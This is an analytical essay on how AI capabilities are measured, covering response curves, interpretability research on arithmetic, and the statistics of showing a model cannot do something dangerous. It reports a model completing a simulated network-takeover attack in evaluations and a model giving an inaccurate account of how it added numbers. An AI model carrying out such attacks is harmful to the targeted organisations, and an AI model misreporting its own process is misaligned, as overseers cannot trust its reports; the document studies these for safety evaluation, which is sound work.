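The engineering view therefore defends benchmarks well, but not capability claims. The team can say that the new version scored higher, and perhaps that users will like it better. If it also says that the model can add, it needs a reason to expect success on sums that weren't in the test. Jo and Wilson's argument matters most when people reuse scores for purposes beyond engineering, such as evidence of scientific progress or safety.

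Others care mainly about whether a benchmark predicts results in actual use. Jo and Wilson agree that a benchmark should ultimately be judged by those results, but think an explicit theory can clarify what a score does and doesn't predict. Burden also considers prediction central to evaluation, and wants evaluators to be more explicit about why they expect their results to hold outside the test.

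The model that drops the carry shows how a theory can improve a prediction. Suppose a company wants to use it for invoices on which 90% of the sums need a carry. A tester who relied on the average score would expect it to get about 55% of those sums right, while one who had estimated its skills separately would expect about 10%.

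## Capabilities as responses to rising difficulty

To predict the invoice results correctly, the tester had to know that carries make sums harder for this model. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) build a general account of capability on this kind of knowledge in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They argue that measuring a capability means finding out how a model's chance of success changes as the task gets harder.

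On their account, a capability is a *disposition*, a stable property that consists in what something would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because a hard enough blow would probably break it, and we can measure its fragility by the force this takes. A model's ability to add similarly concerns how it would answer easy and hard sums, including ones that nobody will ever ask. The general formula is:

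p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct sum. The influences on v are π, the features of the situation, such as the number of digits, and θ, the properties of the model. The bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of a correct sum, given the question and the model. Testers can't observe θ directly, so they keep the model the same, change π and record how often v occurs, which gives a *response curve*.

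Voudouris and colleagues set three requirements for a disposition. It must have a causal basis, meaning properties of the model and the task together cause the success or failure. It must come in degrees, as fragility does. And it must allow comparisons between systems, even ones that have never faced the same questions. The causal requirement matters most for their argument, because it means the tester needs evidence about which features of the task cause the failures, not just a pattern in the scores.

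### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues distinguish *demands*, which make a task harder, from *incentives*, which make a model more or less inclined to do it. A capability varies with demands, and a *propensity* varies with incentives. Extra digits in an addition problem are a demand. When a user asks for forbidden advice, the incentives might include a moral justification, an apparent emergency or signs that somebody is monitoring the conversation. None of these makes the advice harder to write, but each may change how likely the model is to give it.

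The curves may also differ in shape. More of a capability should never make success less likely, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models propensities with a hill-shaped curve, where success is likely only if the propensity is within a certain range. For example, a model that never checks its sums will miss mistakes, and one that checks them endlessly won't finish.

The distinction resembles the one Harding and Sharadin draw between attempting a task and succeeding at it. A single change can affect both. If a model gets fewer sums right when the numbers have 20 digits, the sums may be harder for it, or it may be more inclined to estimate to save effort. A tester who attributes every wrong answer to difficulty would mistake this inclination for a lack of capability.

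### Adding longer numbers

Voudouris and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with identifying which system the claim is about. For example, a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but the glass and box together may survive a fall.

Next, the tester proposes which demands matter. For arithmetic, the paper suggests the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carries. The tester must measure these demands without looking at the model's results. Otherwise, "difficult" would only mean "what this model gets wrong". This is easy for addition, since anyone can count a sum's digits and carries before testing the model. Finally, the tester varies the demands and estimates the probability of success at each level. The measurement is the resulting curve, or a figure taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model is still highly reliable.

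Here is an invented example with two models. Model A is the one from the invoice example, which drops every carry. Model B adds two-digit numbers perfectly but usually loses track of longer ones. The tester gives both models equal numbers of random sums of each length:

| Digits in each number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 17% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 0% |
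| Average | 28% | 28% |

The table shows that, for a shopkeeper who only adds two-digit prices, model B will get all the sums right and model A only about half. The average gives the shopkeeper no reason to prefer either model. Model A does better on all the longer sums, so neither model is simply better at adding, and a comparison has to specify a level of difficulty or a required success rate.

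Model A also shows why the cause matters. Its success rate falls smoothly with length only because longer sums are more likely to involve carries. Each column except the leftmost has a 55% chance of not producing a carry, so the success rate for n-digit numbers is 0.55ⁿ⁻¹. A tester who extended the curve to six digits would correctly predict 5% for random sums, but the model's success rate on six-digit sums without carries is 100%. The tester could discover this by varying the number of digits and the number of carries separately.

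### Objections to averages and item response theory

Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. Five react, so the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to give a higher number, but so could a different choice of indicators. Similarly, a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark depends on which problems the benchmark's makers collected, and doesn't show what made the other problems hard.

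They accept that an average can predict results on problems with the same mix of difficulties, but this doesn't help the shopkeeper, whose sums are all short.

Item response theory (IRT) assigns each question a difficulty, usually estimated from which models fail it. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular. Two questions may have the same estimated difficulty for different reasons, and the estimate doesn't show how to write another equally hard question. They add that the IRT estimate of a model's capability depends on which other models took the test, though the capability itself can't.

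A defender of IRT can answer much of this criticism well. As the paper acknowledges, the circularity isn't part of the theory itself. In the *linear logistic test model*, a version of IRT from the 1970s, a question's difficulty is the sum of contributions from features the tester specifies, such as digits and carries, so this version can predict the difficulty of new questions. Even the usual version can help testers discover which demands matter, because they can estimate difficulties first and then look for features that explain them.

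The objection about other models is serious only when the formula fits badly. If the formula fits all the models, adding more of them may move the zero point of the scale and make the estimates more precise, but it should not systematically change the estimated difference between two models.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Counting carries measures the difficulty of a sum, but most tasks have no such obvious measure. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes increasing levels of demand on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, from 0 to 5 on each scale. On a sample of the questions,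 its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

The scale for length distinguishes a hard question from a collection of easy ones. If a model gets each of ten simple sums right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. An exercise that requires all ten answers is therefore much harder than a single sum, although it takes no more understanding of numbers.

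The researchers tested 15 models and drew a response curve for each model on each scale. They define a model's ability as roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and its average score on the relevant questions was 62%. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the average would fall below 40% but the ability would still be 4.3. This stability is an advantage over an average. However, new level-5 questions, unlike copies, might be harder for Llama in some way that the scale misses, which would lower its estimated ability too.

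Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They scored the predictions by the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictions scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

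A plain average assigns the same probability to every question, so it can't rank them and scores 0.5. Beating it therefore shows little. A better comparison is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict success directly from each question's text. It matched the ratings on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further behind on new benchmarks. This suggests that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

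This is less direct evidence for the 18 abilities, because the program that made the predictions used the questions' ratings together with how easy they were to guess, and had no built-in assumption that success falls steadily as demands rise. The ability profiles are more useful for explaining broad differences. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B solved 90.5% of GSM8K's word problems but only 13.3% of the problems in OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, while a typical GSM8K problem demands no more than level 2 and a typical OlymMATH Hard problem demands level 4 or even 5. This explains why the OlymMATH Hard score is lower, but not why it is as low as 13.3%.

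### Matching models to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to employment in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They estimated the capabilities of six AI systems from 19,535 rated questions and asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most for their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 work activities, from problem solving to building rapport.

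These suitability scores do not estimate how likely a system is to succeed, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Sorting parcels, for example, may depend mostly on spatial reasoning but need very little of it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores only to decide where a pilot would be worthwhile, so the study does not yet support the claim that capability profiles predict success at work.

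To check their method, they simulated 20 agents with known capabilities and tried to recover these from the agents' answers. The method recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92 with the true values). It recovered the agents' overall levels only if all agents shared the same *intercept*, a baseline that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. The correlation was 0.98 with a shared intercept but 0.12 with separate ones, because a capable agent with a low baseline can give the same answers as a less capable agent with a high one. To compare the overall levels of real systems, the researchers therefore had to assume a shared baseline, which they estimated from all the systems together. So at least in this version, a method based on demands also relies on other systems.

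The simulation also used the same formula to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the results show that the method can work if the formula is right, but not that real AI systems follow that formula.

### A theory of tasks

A tester can use any of these methods without knowing how the model works inside. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a tester can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without being able to explain the failure by the model's internal properties. Whether testers need to look inside for other reasons is a separate dispute. The background theory these methods need is about tasks and their effects on the model. It has to specify which demands matter, how to measure them and how they combine.

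The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a long calculation requires both carrying and keeping track of many digits. A model is two points above what the task requires for carrying and two points below for keeping track, on a scale where exactly meeting a requirement gives an even chance of success. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the two differences cancel out and the model should succeed 50% of the time. If the weaker capability alone determines the result, it should succeed 12% of the time. Prunty and colleagues used a compromise that gives more weight to the weaker capability and implies a 21% success rate. They chose it because it recovered the simulated agents' capabilities well, and they leave open whether real tasks work this way.

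It is also doubtful whether what is hard for people is hard for models. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales so that, as a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could solve a question at each level as at the level below. But GPT-4 has trouble counting to numbers that are rare in text, although their rarity hardly matters to a person. Prunty and colleagues similarly warn that human programmers rely heavily on planning, while AI systems may often write the same code by matching patterns. A scale based on people can still predict a model's results if the two kinds of difficulty usually increase together, as the length of the numbers and the number of carries do in random sums, but it will fail on tasks where they don't.

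Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models. They don't regard this as an objection, because people made progress in measuring temperature while holding false theories of heat. Testers can make progress here too by looking for questions with the same ratings but very different success rates. Model A gets some five-digit sums right every time and others wrong every time, which is a clear sign that the number of digits doesn't fully explain their difficulty.

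### From harmless to dangerous tasks

The dispositional account is most promising where testers cannot safely try the task itself. Voudouris and colleagues suggest finding out whether a model could design a dangerous chemical synthesis by testing it on harmless tasks that make the same kinds of demands, then extending the response curve to the dangerous task. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. But engineers can usually check their estimates by breaking samples of the same material, whereas a tester may have no safe way to check a prediction about a chemical weapon.

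Such a prediction assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range. Suppose a model solves 98%, 95% and 88% of harmless chemistry problems at demand levels 1, 2 and 3. The S-shaped curve that IRT uses fits these results and implies a success rate of 50% at level 5. A curve that becomes twice as steep after level 3 fits them equally well but implies a rate of only 12% at level 5. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by predicting the model's results on harmless tasks at levels 4 and 5, then running the tasks to check the predictions.

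The results for new benchmarks are some evidence that predictions from demands can carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but the set contained very few good questions at level 5 or above. The 2025 preprint of Zhou and colleagues' study reports that predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, which were among the strongest in the study. Prediction scores for these models fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on the 0.5-to-1 measure, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the range of questions, including the shortage of very hard ones, which better tests could fix. For now, the method is less reliable for the kind of model most likely to have a dangerous capability.

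The other assumption is that the harmless and dangerous tasks share all the demands that matter. Voudouris and colleagues call finding such shared demands the main scientific challenge. The prediction may be far too high if making a weapon requires a practical skill that none of the harmless problems tests, or far too low if the model has memorised a procedure that would otherwise require difficult reasoning. Testing the model on harder harmless problems would not reveal either mistake. To justify the prediction, the tester needs separate evidence about what the dangerous task requires and how familiar the model is with it.

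## What the inside of a model adds

A tester who sees only a model's answers may not be able to tell whether the model has memorised a procedure or worked it out. *Interpretability* research studies the computation that leads to an answer. One branch, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and explain what each part does.

In one sense, developers already have a complete theory of their models, because anyone with a model's weights can calculate its answer to any sum. But the only way to do so is to run the model on that sum, which is the same as testing it. A more useful theory would be a much shorter description that predicts the model's answers to sums nobody has tried. Addition is a good place to look for one because researchers have studied it closely in several models.

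### Probes, interventions and circuits

When a network processes a prompt, each layer computes lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers use probes to look for a representation of truth. They run sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to label the sentences true or false. If the probe also labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones. A tester studying addition could train a probe to predict whether a sum needs a carry.

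An *intervention* changes a model's activations while it runs, to find out how the output depends on them. In *activation patching*, for example, a researcher runs the model on 23 + 34 and saves the activations for the first number. The researcher then runs it on 63 + 34 but replaces the activations for 63 with the saved ones. If the answer changes from 97 to 57, the model was using those activations to represent the first number.

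*Circuit tracing* tries to identify the steps a model takes from the prompt to the answer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore uses a *replacement model*, which imitates part of the original network with 30 million units called *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a concept that a person can name. For each prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly the features influence one another and the answer, discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so they check it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

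### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The model in that study was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found two main paths that ran in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path worked out the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

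Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The team also intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. This supports the idea of separate paths, although the results did not always fit so well. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, whereas the same reasoning would predict 92.

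When a user asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A tester therefore can't find out how a model adds just by asking it. Haiku gave its answer before its explanation, and the mismatch may not extend to models that write out their working first, because the written steps can then affect the result.

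### Addition by trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three older open models on the same range of 10,000 sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers found that the activations for a number a closely fit this pattern:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

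Here h(a) is the list of activations and C is a table of weights the researchers estimated. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position that goes once around a circle every T numbers. A steady rise combined with a rotation makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole pattern a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the network can add their rotations on each dial. For 27 + 38, the positions are:

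| Numbers per turn | 27 | 38 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 27 | 38 | 65 |

On the dial with ten numbers per turn, for example, 7 plus 8 is 15, which is one full turn and 5 more. The last dial shows 65, the steady term distinguishes 65 from 165, and no step corresponds to carrying.

The longest dial already shows 65, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the short dials compensate for imprecision in GPT-J's activations. When they added numbers using only the best-fitting straight line through those activations, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

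To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched activations between pairs of sums and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. Patching in the real activations raised it by 8.34 points at the most effective layer. Patching in only what the helix formula predicts raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, and patching in a general-purpose compression of the same size raised it by 6.13. Deleting the helix from the activations did about as much damage as deleting the activations entirely. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

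The evidence for the next step is less complete. The researchers identified the layers that combine the two numbers and the later layers that turn the result into an answer. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the numbers, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The pattern for the sum also explained less of what happened in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. Llama may use other methods as well.

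### What the findings predict about other sums

A tester can learn something from both studies about sums nobody has tried. If Haiku works out last digits with a kind of table, it should get all sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 right or wrong for the same reason. Suppose the table had no entry for 7 and 8. The model might then fail on 162 of the 8,100 two-digit sums, or 2%. A random sample of 100 sums would include none of these about 13% of the time, and when it did include some, a couple of failures could look like chance. A tester who knew about the table could check every pair of last digits with 100 questions.

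The same part of the network also does addition in unexpected places. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active when Haiku predicted the year of a journal citation. The journal, *Polymer*, was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku had not simply memorised the answer to 36 + 59, and it gives a tester some reason to expect success in contexts that look nothing like a sum. But success also requires the model to detect that addition is needed and select the right numbers, and the researchers don't yet know how it does this.

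GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Its results on two-digit sums are therefore doubtful evidence of how it would do on 123 + 234, even though a person who can add two-digit numbers can usually add three-digit ones. GPT-J might still succeed, but the helix for two-digit numbers gives no reason to expect it. The helix account also may not apply to other models. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, receives each digit as a separate token, so it needs a further method to combine them.

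Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. A dropped carry could make an answer 10 too low, but sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among these mistakes than among the others. This is evidence against that explanation, although a non-significant result does not rule it out. The researchers think the fault is more likely in the final step, where the network turns the helix into an answer. Numbers that differ by 10 share the same position on all three short dials, so GPT-J also gives fairly high scores to numbers that are 10 away from the correct answer.

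### Is an unfamiliar method still addition?

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf consider it anthropocentric bias to deny that a model has a competence merely because its mechanism differs from the human one. An example is the objection that a model isn't really adding if it estimates a sum and looks up its last digit.

Whether something can add does not seem to depend on how it adds. A pocket calculator works in binary and an abacus user moves beads, and we credit both with adding. People also add single digits using a table they learned at school. If "can add" meant "can add by carrying", most testers would have been asking about the wrong property.

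But the difference between the methods is still evidence about how far each ability extends. Carrying works for numbers of any length because one repeats the same step for each column, so when a child shows that she can carry, we have a reason to expect her to manage longer sums. A helix whose longest dial has 100 positions gives no such reason. We can accept that GPT-J adds two-digit numbers, to the extent that it gets them right, without assuming that its ability extends as far as a person's would.

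It is also unclear how unified a method has to be to count as a single ability. Nikankin and colleagues, in an earlier study cited by Kantamneni and Tegmark, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a definite algorithm. Haiku's two paths fit that description fairly well. A claim about all 8,100 sums depends on whether the rules together cover every case.

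### Information that a model does not use

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. The text "27 + 38" determines that the sum is 65, so a powerful enough probe could learn to add and then "find" the sum in the activations of a network that never calculates it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the general point with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no cognitive system is involved.

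The choice of concept can also mislead. Friedman and Duede discuss probes of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the board by black and white or by the current player and the opponent. Likewise, a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two are usually the same.

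Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by intervening on its internals. Millière and Buckner cite a study that erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's activations. The model then became worse at matching verbs to nouns, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

Jacqueline Harding, who later developed the conditional analysis with Sharadin, proposed three criteria in 2023 for when activations represent a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses them in detail. Applied to carrying, they are:

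- *Information*: the activations carry information about whether the sum needs a carry.
- *Use*: the model uses this information to do the sum.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong, for example by indicating a carry in 23 + 34.

A researcher could force the "carry" pattern into the model's activations during 23 + 34, which needs no carry. If the model then answered 67 instead of 57, the test would show both that it uses the pattern and that the pattern can mislead it.

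The third criterion addresses a gap in the first. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone doesn't show that those states misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* nevertheless rejects the third criterion. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither can do so alone. GPT-J may be an example, since it can represent the sum correctly and still give the wrong answer if its mistakes arise in the final step.

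These distinctions help with a model that seems to "have" a skill that never appears in its output. Suppose a probe reads the correct sum from the activations of a model that always drops the carry. If the model doesn't use this information, the probe may be doing the adding, and there is little reason to credit the model with the skill. If the model uses the information to spot mistakes in people's sums, it can check addition even though it can't report the answer. If fine-tuning has added a step that blocks correct answers, disabling that step should restore them. That result would be good evidence that the model contains a working addition circuit, but it wouldn't show that any prompt can make the model answer correctly, which is what a user usually wants to know.

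### More than one circuit

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, searching the network for two candidate algorithms, and found both, in a total of 159 places. In another experiment, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training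 a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but did not generally leave a single explanation.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that researchers should expect one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which description is the real one, and different descriptions suit different purposes. This view is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

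How much this matters depends on the claim. The network computes XOR under every explanation, so that capability claim holds whichever is correct. The choice of explanation matters when rival circuits fit every sum a tester has tried but predict different answers to others. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

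Tools can also introduce errors. Lindsey and colleagues built their replacement model with a cross-layer transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested such transcoders on a toy model whose real computation was known. The transcoders sometimes turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step paths, which gave the right outputs but hid how the model had reached them. This is a reason for caution about Haiku's parallel paths, although the interventions on the original model provide some independent support for them.

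An explanation may cover only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations have since replicated and extended this work. That makes the method more credible, but explaining how a model adds 36 and 59 is still weak evidence that researchers could explain how a model plans a chemical synthesis.

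### Do testers need to look inside?

Harding and Sharadin think that testers sometimes need evidence from inside the model, because a behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs. Internal evidence can also help when a suitable behavioural test is hard to design. For example, when Haiku is given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly answers "Austin". It could have memorised this or first worked out that the state is Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. They also found that it used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time. A tester who assumed that the model must either remember or reason would have missed that it did both.

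Voudouris and colleagues hold that measuring a disposition is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability. This is consistent with their requirement that a capability have a causal basis, because a tester can show that a feature of the task causes failures just by varying that feature.

This is correct, so a response curve can support a capability claim even if nobody understands the model. But the tester still has to choose which demands to vary and how far to extend the curve. Someone who thinks of addition as carrying would count carries, which may be the wrong demand for GPT-J. The same person might extend a curve from two-digit to three-digit numbers without suspecting that the model represents them differently. For addition, testing a few three-digit sums would show whether the curve holds, with less work than any study of activations. Internal evidence is more valuable when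 testing the model on the harder task is dangerous.

Friedman and Duede argue that interpretability must be grounded in behaviour. They are mainly concerned with whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They point out that a person can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as when a builder plans for a high price to be safe. To tell belief from acceptance, we vary the evidence and the practical stakes and watch what the person does. A probe that finds a "truth direction" in the activations can't make this distinction, because either state could produce that direction. They therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour across many realistic contexts.

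Other philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, trust internal evidence more, because researchers have complete access to a model's activations and much less behavioural evidence than they have for people. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Their argument is strongest against probes used on their own and weaker against interventions, which already measure effects on behaviour and which researchers could repeat in different contexts. The argument also applies more to belief than to addition, where everyone agrees on what counts as the right answer.

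Still, the studies of addition support their general point. Researchers could label a feature "ends in 5" only because they had seen which sums activate it and how the answer changes without it. Williams and colleagues add that a model's pattern of failures can help identify its algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark got their evidence against a dropped carry by checking which sums GPT-J got wrong, which didn't require access to its weights.

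## Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to show that it can't help anyone make a chemical weapon or take over a company's network. This is a *negative capability claim*, a statement that a model cannot do a task, or cannot do it above a stated rate. On the usual account of "can", one possible success is enough to make a positive claim true, so a negative claim requires failure in every case:

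"M cannot do T" is true if and only if ∀c ∈ C: M does not do T under c

Here ∀ means "for every", and C is the set of conditions the claim covers. For a dangerous task, C may include every prompt, tool and number of attempts available to an attacker. The claim is false if the model succeeds under any of these conditions, and a thousand failed attempts may still leave most of them untested.

Claims that a language model cannot do something dangerous are almost never literally true, because random sampling could produce almost any text by extreme luck. A more useful claim is that the model's chance of success on one attempt is below some threshold p₀ under all conditions in C.

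### What three successes show

A claim that a model can do something needs much less evidence than a claim that it cannot. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs.

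Three successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate (the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%), but they are strong evidence that the model can attack this network. Even if a system had a 50% chance of passing each step by luck, it would complete all 32 steps only about once in four billion runs.

The institute needed further assumptions to say anything about other networks, and it made only modest ones. It concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

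In May, the institute tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The improvement could be chance, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large over a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten runs.

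Anyone who concluded in April that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong a month later, when a newer version with the same name completed it. Cooling Tower tests whether a model can attack industrial equipment, but the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the equipment. Its failure was therefore little evidence about whether it could attack the equipment, and the institute didn't conclude that it couldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview to people testing different versions.

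### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers run a model 300 times on a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the runs are independent and the chance of success on each is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, n failures and no successes give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

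If the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once and can expect about ten successes. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts carry no more than a 5% risk of any success, testers would need about 58,000 runs without a success. Whether repeated attempts are a concern depends on the task. Someone attacking a computer system can often tell at once whether an attempt worked and try again with little effort, while someone following a faulty recipe for a weapon may lose months on each failure.

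Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat a negative claim as a one-sided statistical test. The tester starts by supposing that the rate is at least p₀, and gives this up only if it would make so few successes very unlikely. For a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model, the standard calculation gives these requirements:

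| Successes observed | Runs needed to conclude that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A test can also be too small to confirm a claim that is true. If a model's real success rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, 299 runs will include at least one success 78% of the time, so the tester usually won't be able to clear the model. A test of 20 runs can't clear any model at this threshold, because 20 failures in 20 runs still leave an upper limit of 14% on its success rate. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the policy claims based on them.

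Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a way to reduce the number of runs, based on a *sequential probability ratio test*. After each run, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far are under a low success rate than under a high one. With rates of 0.1% and 1%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction, they can stop when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in favor of either rate. Reaching that ratio for the low rate takes 326 runs if there are no successes, and each success adds about 254. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 628 to keep both risks that low. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their method needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

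Testing for many dangers at once requires a further correction. If a model were exactly at the threshold for 20 tasks, and the tests were independent, a 5% risk of wrongly clearing it on each task would give a 64% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, each then needs 597 runs without a success instead of 299.

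### Conditions nobody sampled

These calculations cover only the conditions that the runs sampled. The model described earlier adds correctly only when the prompt begins with three worked examples. A tester could ask it "What is x + y?" 300,000 times without the examples and correctly report a success rate near zero for that prompt, even though the model would get every sum right if the examples were included.

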